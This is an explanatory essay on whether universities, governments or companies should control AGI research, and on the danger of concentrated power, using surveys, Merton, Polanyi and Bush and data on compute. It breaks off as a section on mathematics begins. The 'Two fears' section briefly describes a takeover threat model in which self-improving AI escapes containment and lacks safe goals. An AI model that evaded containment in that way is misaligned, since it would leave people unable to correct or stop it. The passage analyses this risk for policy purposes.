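# Who Should Control AGI Research: Universities, Governments or Companies, and the Danger of Concentrated Power

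## The question and who could be in charge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. For decades it was a research ambition that had little effect on anyone outside the field. Several large companies now say they intend to build it, and people disagree about whether universities, governments or companies should direct the research. Universities would treat it as open science, governments in some countries answer to voters, and companies already do most of the work. Much of the disagreement comes from a worry that a few people who directed such a system might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. One proposed remedy is to keep the research in academic science, where nobody can easily hide a discovery.

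### The basic terms

AGI has no generally accepted definition, as *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) notes in a footnote. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a group that tests AI systems, quotes an early definition from 1997 by Mark Gubrud, who was writing about international security. He described systems that could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, from matching unskilled people to outperforming every skilled person. Other definitions use economic measures, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

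A law or contract that takes effect "when AGI arrives" would do so at very different times under these definitions. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that can't do a biologist's job, or have a system that can do that job long before it earns that much. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January on a discussion whose participants wanted to stop using benchmark scores and ask instead whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long stretches, or change military and strategic outcomes. That approach seems better for questions of control, since each of those describes something the system's owner could do to other people.

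Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A model is no longer considered frontier once more capable systems appear.

A modern AI model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. During training, computers feed the model a piece of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are called the weights. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put that file online for anyone to download, and no one has a practical way to recall the copies.

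Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per piece of text. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text, that gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 475 years. Ten thousand such chips, which somebody has to own, would take a little over 17 days.

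Pure science is research that people do to understand something and publish openly, without direction from a buyer or ministry. Research can have only some of these features, as when a company laboratory publishes everything or a university laboratory works under a defense contract. The essay Keep the Future Human says that AI was until recently largely an academic problem driven by curiosity, and then became much more of an engineering business. The essay adds that few researchers in the earlier period paid much attention to the benefits or dangers of what they were making.

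Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, suggest this is because a project with intellectual motives is more likely to see building AGI as worthwhile in itself, and so to neglect the consequences. The academic projects in their catalog had done relatively little on safety, which fits that explanation. Because pure motives don't guarantee careful conduct, a case for universities has to argue for both.

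### What control consists of

"Who controls this AI?" has no single answer until someone specifies the decision. At least six powers are in play:

1. Choosing the research questions. Somebody decides whether next year's effort goes into persuading customers, finding software flaws or understanding how the model works.
2. Owning the computers. The owner can decline to run a model, or switch it off.
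3. Holding the weights. Without them the computers run something else.
4. Deciding what to publish: results, methods, code, or the weights themselves.
5. Deciding who may use the system, and for what.
6. Receiving the income, which pays for the next round of computers and researchers.

Different parties can hold these at once. Fitzgerald and colleagues found a group of university AGI projects, many of them with money from military research agencies such as the Pentagon's DARPA. Suppose a project funded by DARPA trains a model and posts the weights online. DARPA shaped the research question by deciding what to fund, the university owns the computers, and the professor decided to publish. Anyone, including a foreign army, can now download the weights and use the model for any purpose, and there may be no profit for anyone.

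The powers are not equally strong. Someone who has the weights and the computers can run a system in secret, whatever others have decided about research or publication. The right to publish gives little power to someone without computers. Income can also be separate from control over decisions, because a shareholder may collect profits and have no vote.

This makes "put AGI research in the universities" a vaguer proposal than it sounds. A university could choose its questions and publish its answers while renting all its computers from a company that can cut off its access. "Put the government in charge" is also vague, since it might mean a ministry that owns the data centers or one that only approves new products. A useful question about any such plan is which of the six powers would change hands.

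### What AGI researchers thought in 2009

People in the field were already arguing about who should control AGI research when it was a fringe pursuit. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a specialist conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. The other ten included heads of research at small organizations, two corporate researchers, a nonprofit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four participants said they were actively doing AI research.

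For the relevant question, respondents imagined the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, which means holding a conversation well enough to pass as a person. Its builder could be an open-source project, the US military, or a private for-profit company. Respondents estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome for each builder. Because the question took the builder as given, the answers don't show which one was likely to build AGI first.

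The experts' estimates varied widely. Four put the risk above 60% whoever the builder was. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The rest thought the builder's identity changed the odds, but they disagreed about which builder was safer. In a later summary of the results, Fitzgerald and colleagues say opinions diverged especially over open-source and military development. This disagreement makes the estimates a poor basis for choosing an institution.

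None of the scenarios put a university in charge, so the group, a slim majority of whom were academics, was never asked whether academics would be safer. The closest scenario was an open-source project, but publishing code is only one practice of academic science, and a loose group of volunteers can do it without any of the others.

Some of the respondents' comments concern institutions, mostly in relation to funding. Several disliked the idea of a "Manhattan Project" that would put huge sums into one approach, and preferred modest grants to a variety of groups. Some expected large funding to slow research because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. One thought that it "increases corruption in a field and its oppression of dissenting views". The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), also reports skepticism about massive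 funding, especially when it goes to only a few approaches. These remarks count against a single state crash program. They also reflect poorly on universities, because the case for academic science relies on the same scholars whom money would distract.

The skepticism about money matters because it affects who could control AGI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that forecasts moved by only a few years when participants imagined an extra $100 billion in funding (a typo made it $1 billion on some forms). Many of the experts expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. As late as 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that AGI could emerge anywhere with enough research talent and "modest computing resources".

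METR attributes the large gains in language models to more compute, data and parameters, along with better algorithms. If ideas are scarce, researchers hold the power over AGI because they can quit and take their ideas with them, but if computers are scarce, the power belongs to whoever owns the data center. Most of the AGI-09 respondents seem to have been picturing a world where ideas were scarce, which is not how things have gone.

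A sample of 21 people supports only rough estimates. Four of them, or 19%, gave a single figure for all three builders. Even if the 21 had been drawn at random from all AGI researchers, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 8% and 40%. The sample was not random, and AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably much more optimistic than most about how soon human-level AI will come. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that about 85% of 60 respondents at the 2011 conference expected AGI to benefit humankind. More than 200 people had registered, so most of the audience didn't answer.

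The milestone is also out of date. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported, in a paper that METR cites, that large language models pass the Turing test. The median AGI-09 respondent had given even odds of that happening by 2040. The comparison isn't exact, because the organizers steered anyone who asked toward an hour-long version of the test that chatbots would find harder to game. Still, a system that can pass for human in conversation turned out to be less capable than the human-level AGI respondents had in mind, and their risk estimates don't transfer neatly to either.

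A second small poll, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), collected 35 forms at an Oxford conference in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. Participants estimated how likely different kinds of organization were to develop human-level machine intelligence first. Their estimates for industry, academia and the military showed no statistically significant difference, which fifteen years later seems to overestimate academia's chances. Participants who gave open-source projects better odds of getting there first also tended to expect an extremely good outcome (a correlation of 0.64). This is a correlation between beliefs and doesn't show that open-source development is safer. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the whole poll with "a large grain of salt".

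A larger sample fixes only part of this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) surveyed a far larger group, and it also cautions that its respondents' expertise is in AI research. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how a defense ministry or a board of directors will behave once it owns one. The AGI-09 survey shows only that, in 2009, a small group of people who had thought hard about AGI disagreed about who could safely control it.

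### Who holds the powers now

In 2020 the field still looked fairly mixed. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. About half were in private corporations, and only nine had identifiable military connections. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne.

By December 2026 companies hold most of the six powers at the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. They choose their own research questions, keep the weights of their best models private, decide what to publish, and set the terms of use for their customers. Income goes to them, their investors, and the firms that supply chips and data centers. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* describes data, skilled scientists and computing power as concentrated in a few large private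 companies and lacking in academic institutions. University researchers can still choose their own questions and publish the answers, but few can train a model near the frontier.

Open-weight models are the main exception. The best ones come from Chinese companies and trail the frontier by some months. A company that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over who uses the model and for what, though it still decides what to research next.

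Governments have less control than one might expect, and most of it is over how AI is used. In 2023 *Towards best practices in AGI safety* described the EU's AI Act as still a proposal. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. One participant in Sandberg and Bostrom's poll noted that government and military AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom presumed that states would quickly take over any breakthrough that looked strategic, but no state has yet taken over any of the three leading American developers.

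### Two fears

Some AGI-09 respondents worried more about AGI itself, and others more about the people who would control it. People still disagree about which is the greater concern.

The first fear is AI that nobody controls. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* stresses the advantages of digital minds: once one copy learns a skill, every copy can have it, and more computing power makes each copy faster. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum identified six conditions for one version of the danger, which Fitzgerald and colleagues summarize. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, must be possible, and somebody must create the initial AI that begins improving itself. People must fail to contain it and fail to give it safe goals. It must also not develop safe goals on its own or be deterred from acting.

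All six conditions have to hold, so the overall probability is the product of their probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If each were 80%, the total would be about 26%. Lowering any one of them lowers the total, and the powers listed earlier affect them. Whoever chooses the research questions influences whether anyone creates that first AI, and whoever holds the weights and the computers largely decides how well people contain it.

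The second fear is that a few people will have firm control of AI. Keep the Future Human warns that economic, social and political power, perhaps more than nation states have, could pass to a few private interests that don't answer to the public. This could happen even if the AI works as its owners ask, because everyone else would have lost the means to object.

The two fears lead to opposite policies. People who mostly fear losing control of AI will want few laboratories, closely guarded weights and slow publication, while those who mostly fear the owners will want many laboratories and open results, and will see the guarded weights as the problem. Much therefore depends on how hard advanced AI is to control. If it is very hard, every additional developer adds another chance of disaster. If it is fairly easy, the owners become the bigger worry, and giving one small group all six powers is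 about the worst arrangement available.

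## How academic science limits the power of any one group

People who want AGI research in universities usually argue that no single group in academic science can keep an important discovery to itself for long, because researchers publish what they find, others check it, and anyone may then use it. Whether that would hold for AGI depends on the details, most of which three writers set out in the mid-twentieth century, when scientists had recently seen what war and dictatorship could do to their profession.

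### What scientists expect of each other

The American sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), described four norms that scientists enforce on one another. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it, and opening scientific careers to anyone with the ability. Common ownership, which Merton called "communism", means that findings belong to everyone. Disinterestedness means that scientists do honest work even when cheating would benefit them. Organized skepticism means withholding belief until the evidence is in, including on subjects that a church, a business or a government would prefer scientists not to examine.

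Common ownership is the norm that matters most for questions of power. It gives discoverers recognition for a discovery but no other claim on it. Recognition depends on publication, so a scientist who hides a finding gives up the only reward. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who left important results unpublished. Aldous Huxley thought this selfish and antisocial, even though Cavendish had no ulterior motive for his secrecy.

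Merton knew of no satisfactory evidence that science recruits unusually honest people. He attributed the apparent rarity of fraud to the ability of fellow experts to test the results. A plan for AGI based on this argument wouldn't have to assume that professors are unusually honest, but it would require that other experts be able to test their work. Merton also thought this restraint weakens when scientists deal with laypeople, who often can't tell a real claim from a spurious one. A company is in roughly the same position when it announces a new model to customers and investors.

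The same essay has examples of the norms failing. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a nationalist manifesto, and scientists on both sides of the war later accused the enemy's researchers of dishonesty and incompetence. Patents continually conflict with the norms, because a patent gives one party the right to use an invention and often to keep everyone from using it. Einstein and some other physicists took out patents defensively, to make sure the public could use their work. Later sociologists proposed that scientists also follow "counternorms", such as secrecy. So scientists feel pressure from the norms to varying degrees, and war or enough money can outweigh it.

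### Coordination without a boss

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, asked how thousands of scientists work together without anyone directing them. He compared them to people assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. Dividing the pieces equally among the helpers to work on separately would be useless, since few pieces in any one share fit together. The helpers do much better working in sight of one another, because whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next pieces that now fit. Scientists do this by reading each other's published results, and without access to those results, each would soon run out of problems worth solving.

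Putting one person in charge of the puzzle would limit the group to what that person could see. Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science virtually to a standstill.

Authority in this system is also spread out. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes a little of the neighboring fields, and these overlapping areas connect every field from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi described the resulting authority as "established between scientists, not above them". It is still considerable, because scientists use it to decide who gets a university post, which papers are published and what the textbooks contain. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments with revolutionary implications. Other physicists could find no fault in them, but didn't believe them and ignored them. Polanyi thought the physicists had lost nothing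 by doing so, but accepted that the same habit would sometimes suppress good work.

In his jigsaw argument, Polanyi imagined all the helpers losing sight of one another, but the argument doesn't cover a helper who watches the whole table and hides only his own corner. That helper gets the full benefit of the others' work and gives up only credit. This gap matters a great deal for AGI because a closed laboratory that reads every public paper and publishes little is in the same position, and a company can offer its researchers money instead of recognition.

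Polanyi's evidence against central planning is also weaker than his conclusion requires. His main example comes from Britain in 1945 and 1946, when the Royal Society compiled vague lists of neglected subjects for universities to take up, which the universities seem to have ignored. This shows one committee failing at a task that few people wanted done. Polanyi also deliberately excluded the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories, where one would look for examples of successful direction. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Hartl (2012) takes the warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks the main conclusions should be more moderate, which seems right.

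### Public money without public orders

Whoever pays for research can usually direct it. The engineer Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research, tried to solve this problem in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a July 1945 report to the president. The report eventually led to the creation of the National Science Foundation, which has republished it (NSF, 2023). According to Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, many American scientists had once opposed government support because of the control it might bring, but the war changed their minds.

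Vannevar Bush defined basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends". He argued that companies would neglect it because it has no immediate commercial use, and that government departments would neglect it because they have to show quick results. That left universities and a few research institutes, which had little money. Universities were never the big spenders in American science, even in the period now remembered as their best. In 1940 colleges and universities spent $31 million on research, while industry and government spent about $309 million, nearly all of it on applied work.

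Bush proposed a public agency that would work under five rules:

1. It would have stable funds for years at a time.
2. Citizens chosen for their interest in the work and their ability to promote it would run it.
3. It would give grants and contracts to outside organizations and operate no laboratories of its own.
4. The universities would keep control of their own policy, staff and methods.
5. The agency would answer to the president and Congress for the money.

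Of the six powers over AI, the plan separates paying for research from choosing the questions. It also keeps the government from owning the results it pays for. The government would normally get a free license to use any patents for its own purposes, and universities would not have to patent anything.

Military research was a large exception. Bush wrote that only the government could undertake it, partly because "it must be carried on in secret", though he wanted civilians to direct the long-range part with money straight from Congress. Anyone who thinks of AGI as a weapon can therefore cite Bush to support taking it out of the open system. People who cite him in favor of open AGI research need to argue that it is more like medical research, such as the work on penicillin, than military research, such as the work on radar.

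The case for universities over industry has also weakened. Bush thought normal industrial laboratories seldom made satisfactory progress in basic science. But in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington for work on proteins. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe universities as quietly disoriented by a prize for research that a corporate laboratory had conceived, carried out and paid for. In its foreword to Bush's report, the NSF concedes that the line between basic and applied research has blurred.

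### One result, from grant to reuse

Suppose a doctoral student at a public university finds a way to train equally capable AI models with half the computing power.

A panel of scientists recommends which grants an agency should fund, and a researcher turned down by one agency can apply to another, or to a foundation or a company. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. In the last five of those years, about 51% of papers acknowledged public or nonprofit funding, 10% acknowledged industry funding, and 39% acknowledged none. No single funder could have stopped research in the field, though a government can do a lot of damage in its own country. Polanyi mentions that the Soviet Union stopped genetics research for twenty-five years.

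Once the student and the adviser make a discovery, they could keep it secret, but other groups working on related problems may find it too. If ten groups each have a 20% chance of finding the same trick within a year, the chance that none of them does is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With only two such groups, it is 64%. Secrecy is therefore unlikely to keep a discovery exclusive for long in a crowded field, but it has a fairly good chance when hardly anybody else can do the work.

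Publishing benefits the student, because the paper leads to a degree and a job. Once it is out, thousands of people have copies that nobody can take back. (Some of them may want to misuse it, which is a serious problem of its own.) The adviser can't own the idea unless the university patents it.

Next, referees look for errors in the paper before publication, and rivals look for them afterwards. They work at other institutions, often in other countries, so the adviser can't order them to stop. A rival who finds a mistake earns some of the same recognition the student was hoping for.

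Another group then tries to replicate the result. If the technique works on small models, a few chips are enough to test it. If it only works on models the size of the leading ones, almost no university can afford the training needed to test it, and only employees of a few companies can check the claim. Merton's explanation for scientific honesty no longer applies in that case. Chesterman and Loy report that universities already find it increasingly hard to reproduce or contest the results of proprietary models.

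Finally, everyone may use the method, but they don't benefit equally. An open result prevents anyone from monopolizing the idea, but it doesn't change who has the computers. If the method doubles what each chip can do, a university with 100 chips can do what used to take 200, and a company with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 200,000. The company still has a thousand times as much effective computing power, and the absolute gap has doubled.

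University research has already helped create one of the most powerful companies in the world. The PageRank algorithm, which ranks web pages and drove Google's rise, came out of graduate work at Stanford, and Stanford patented it.

### No say over the uses

Academic science therefore limits two of the six powers fairly well: choosing the questions and deciding what to publish. It does much less to limit who owns the computers, and almost nothing to limit how people use the results.

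Polanyi provides the best illustration, apparently without meaning to. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC program where they had to name possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. Within months the first atomic bomb had exploded, converting mass into energy as Einstein's equation describes. Polanyi told the story to show that nobody can steer research toward useful ends, because its uses depend on later discoveries that nobody can foresee. By the same reasoning, nobody can steer pure research away from harmful ends, and the physicists who published on relativity had no say in the bombing of Hiroshima.

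The people building AGI can already name plenty of uses for it, so a defender of open science could argue that AGI is different. This helps their case less than it might, because foreseeing a use gives a scientist a reason to hold a result back, which the norm of common ownership forbids. Openness does offer warning, because if everyone can read how far the research has got, voters, journalists and rival governments have some time to react before one group uses it for its own purposes. They would still need laws, or some other way of acting on what they had read.

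In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that there is no neutral list of important research questions, because which truths are worth finding depends on what people care about. In his view, when scientists choose the questions by themselves, research serves their interests and those of their funders, and everyone else lives with the outcome. His standard, "well-ordered science", is the agenda that representatives of a society's different viewpoints would agree on if experts first explained the options and the representatives took each other's needs seriously. He rejects a popular vote on research projects because it would let uninformed preferences win.

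Polanyi thought the general public couldn't take part in the setting where discoveries happen, and that academic science had to govern itself like a foreign territory. For most research that arrangement seems reasonable, because a bad choice of topic in, say, medieval history does the public very little harm. But curiosity might be an excellent motive for an AGI researcher and still be a poor reason to impose the result on eight billion other people.

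The weakness of Kitcher's proposal is that the ideal discussion never takes place. Someone has to say what it would have concluded, and people will disagree about that in the same ways they already do. The proposal works better as a standard for judging actual arrangements. Company executives who choose AI projects for profit do badly by this standard, and so do professors who choose projects out of interest. Bush's fifth rule, which makes the funding agency answer to elected officials, does a little better.

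### Who pays the professors

Academic independence also depends on funders letting researchers choose their own questions. Of the 15 academic AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found active in 2020, six had military connections, mostly grants for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the projects were setting their own goals, because eight of the nine projects with military connections, academic or not, said they wanted to advance knowledge. Stated goals are weak evidence of this, because even if every applicant sincerely wants to advance knowledge, a funder can pick the ones whose knowledge it can use.

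Company money has attracted more suspicion. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with tobacco companies, which for decades funded academics through the Council for Tobacco Research. The council gave out hundreds of millions of dollars, which produced a considerable amount of good research. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Those in charge of funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive.

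The tobacco case is worrying because all four of Merton's norms could have held throughout. The researchers could have been honest, the papers open, and every result replicable. Criticism and replication catch wrong answers, but they don't help when nobody has the money to study a question. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that public health had peer review all along and did not regard it as a solution to tobacco money. They would rather cut or severely limit the financial ties than rely on researchers to disclose them.

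It is less clear how far the comparison with tobacco applies to AI. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies intend to distort research, though nobody could prove the tobacco companies' intentions either until lawsuits brought out their internal documents. The two researchers do show many ties between technology companies and academics. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had an organizer with a current or recent tie to a big technology company. The exception, a workshop on financial services, featured four heads of AI from big banks. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research* (2022) cites an estimate by Abdalla and Abdalla that 58% of AI ethics faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from big technology companies. These are among the universities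 where one would expect the figure to be highest.

According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), an academic who also has a company affiliation has a conflict of interest by definition, though that doesn't mean the person acts on it. The paper also lists respectable reasons for working with industry, such as access to large private datasets and expensive materials.

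Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of conference papers acknowledging industry money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders and the data leave out NeurIPS. Between 2018 and 2022, about 12% of industry-funded papers reached a high citation threshold, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers cited each other only about 2% more often than they cited work with other kinds of funding. Companies may be buying influence, or they may be picking the best researchers and lending them better computers. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and the data end just as the chatbot boom began.

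### The safety record of academic projects

Spreading power among many universities would be a poor trade-off if universities were careless about safety. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to list every active AGI project worldwide and found 45. As in the 2020 survey, academic projects were less likely than corporate ones to be active on safety. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of Baum's survey describes academic projects as "especially absent on safety".

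For the 2020 update, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched more widely, recoded the original list, and identified which newly found projects already existed in 2017. The middle column below is the fair comparison with 2020.

| | 2017, original list | 2017, with later finds | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| At private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
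| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Acknowledge safety issues only | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismiss safety concerns | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No position found | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The number of academic projects fell by more than a quarter in three years, while attitudes to safety hardly changed. The decline happened largely because project leaders retired or left for other jobs, and a project that depends on one professor can end when that professor leaves.

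Universities and companies differed little on safety in the 2020 data. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were active on safety or acknowledged the issue, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). One more academic project mentioning safety on its website would have erased the difference. Purely nonprofit projects did best, at 3 of 4, but four projects are too few to conclude much from.

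The surveys also rely on public statements, and companies, unlike professors, have commercial reasons to advertise their concern for safety. They include deep-learning research, the kind behind today's language models, only if a project explicitly aimed at AGI, so they exclude most university machine-learning groups. They also exclude the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on safety and wasn't trying to build an AGI. On this evidence, universities look no safer than companies, and probably not much worse.

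A scientist can follow all four of Merton's norms while building something dangerous, because the norms concern whether a claim is true and who may use it. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest review boards that would examine risky AGI research before it goes ahead. Such boards might well help, but they would be an addition to academic science and would limit the freedom that Polanyi and Bush wanted to protect.

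### Whom the public trusts

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported a survey of 2,000 American adults in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). About 50% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49% had that much confidence in the US military. Technology companies did somewhat worse, and Facebook came last, with more than four in ten people saying they had no confidence in it. Universities are far less secretive than the military but were trusted about equally, so openness is probably not the reason people trusted them.

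The interviews took place in June 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew's questions were about companies and government, so they don't show whether people would trust universities more. Gallup found that general confidence in American higher education fell from 48% in 2018 to 36% in 2023, then recovered to 42% in 2025. People can trust a chemistry department and still be angry about tuition, but public trust in universities is a weaker basis for a plan than it was in 2018.

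Chesterman and Loy treat that trust as the basis of academic authority, by which they mean the ability to judge knowledge independently of political and commercial power. They think universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and shouldn't try. They want universities to judge the quality of research instead, track where results come from and whether they hold up, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This would preserve the criticism and replication that Merton relied on while others build AGI, but the critics would depend on the companies for access to the models.

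## Why frontier AI research left the universities

University researchers now depend on companies for access to the best AI models, but they used to build those models themselves. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom. Google bought their start-up the following year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, estimates that training AlexNet emitted about 0.01 tons of carbon dioxide, while training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 emitted about 72,816 tons. Emissions are a crude measure of effort because they depend on where the electricity comes from, but a roughly seven-million-fold increase is too large for that to explain.

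Companies pulled ahead of universities in computing power, data and people. Computing power probably matters most, because much of the data is useless without it and many of the people went where the computers were.

### What a training run costs

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per weight per token, or C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training text. About two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, are used to predict the next token, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the weight.

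A model with 2 trillion parameters and 83 trillion tokens of training text would need about 10²⁷ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the theoretical speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 690 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $1.4 billion. A company would need about 290,000 chips to finish in 100 days, while a university with 500 chips would need about 158 years.

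Real figures are similar to those round numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost about $490 million to train. Outsiders can't make the same calculation precisely for the leading companies' newest models because, as Stanford HAI notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. The trend is clearer. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

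The final training run is also only part of the cost. Developers try many ideas that fail before they commit to one, and those experiments use chips too. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models.

A company can hope to earn back the cost of a model from its customers, but a university that spent $1.4 billion on one and published everything, as Merton's norm of common ownership requires, would have nothing left to sell. So the openness that makes academic science attractive as a check on power also makes this kind of research hard for universities to fund.

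### How wide the gap is

Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies made 87, or 91.6%. Companies and universities made five together, and academia made one by itself. OpenAI made 19. Since 2014, the most productive universities have been Stanford and Tsinghua, with 26 models each.

The count comes from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, selecting models for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation rather than including every model. Universities also get no credit for ideas that first appear in someone else's model, so the count is a better measure of who builds frontier systems than of who contributes to the science.

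Universities lost the lead in building large AI models before there was a mass market for chatbots. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, by which time its models were on average 29 times as big as academic ones. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the money that arrived afterwards widened the gap.

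Ownership of AI supercomputers has also shifted toward companies. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies held about 40% of the computing power in their dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Their data cover only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, but the direction of the shift is hard to doubt.

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 17.1 million H100s. Together, they could finish the $1.4 billion run in under two days. The 500-chip university owns about 0.003% of that total. Because the total has been growing 3.3-fold a year, the university would have to more than triple its cluster every year to keep that share.

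Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Most could use between one and eight AI chips at a time, and only about a tenth had access to the H100, then one of the best available. The sample is small, and researchers dissatisfied with their computing resources may have been more likely to respond.

### Data and people

Data used to be the most equally available of the three inputs because anyone could download the public web, but this is changing. According to Stanford HAI, leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and in one set of projections from Epoch AI, developers will use up the supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have responded by buying access to private collections. In May 2025 the New York Times licensed its content to Amazon for training, and Meta was reportedly in similar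 talks with news organizations soon after. Few university departments could afford to bid against these companies.

Developers can also use models to generate training text. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that such text can replace real text in the first, largest stage of training, though it helps in later stages that shape a model's behavior and reasoning. Generating good synthetic text takes a good model and many chips, so this remedy also favors organizations that already have both.

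Students were the first to leave. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that 21% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Professors also left. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted roughly 220 in AI who moved from North American universities to companies between 2004 and 2018, though some kept a part-time university post. They found that students at those universities went on to start fewer AI companies. Both sets of figures are old, and companies' offers have become larger since.

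Researchers are drawn to AI companies by more than money. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies, whose staff use models months ahead of anything the public can get. At OpenAI, they write, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor. Their account of the departures is based on personal observation, not a count. The 3.1 figure matters more, because it means a company can now turn computing power into something like extra researchers. Universities once had more clever people than any company, but that advantage shrinks as computers become able to do the same work.

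Frazier and Chandar worry that society will lose the expertise to govern what the companies build. A regulator who wants independent advice on a frontier model needs someone who understands it and doesn't work for the company that built it, and there are fewer such people every year.

### When a company leads a science: mathematics in autumn 2026

In 2026, mathematics became the clearest example of what happens when a company leads a field. It might have seemed the field companies were least likely to take over, since mathematicians need little beyond a library and each other.

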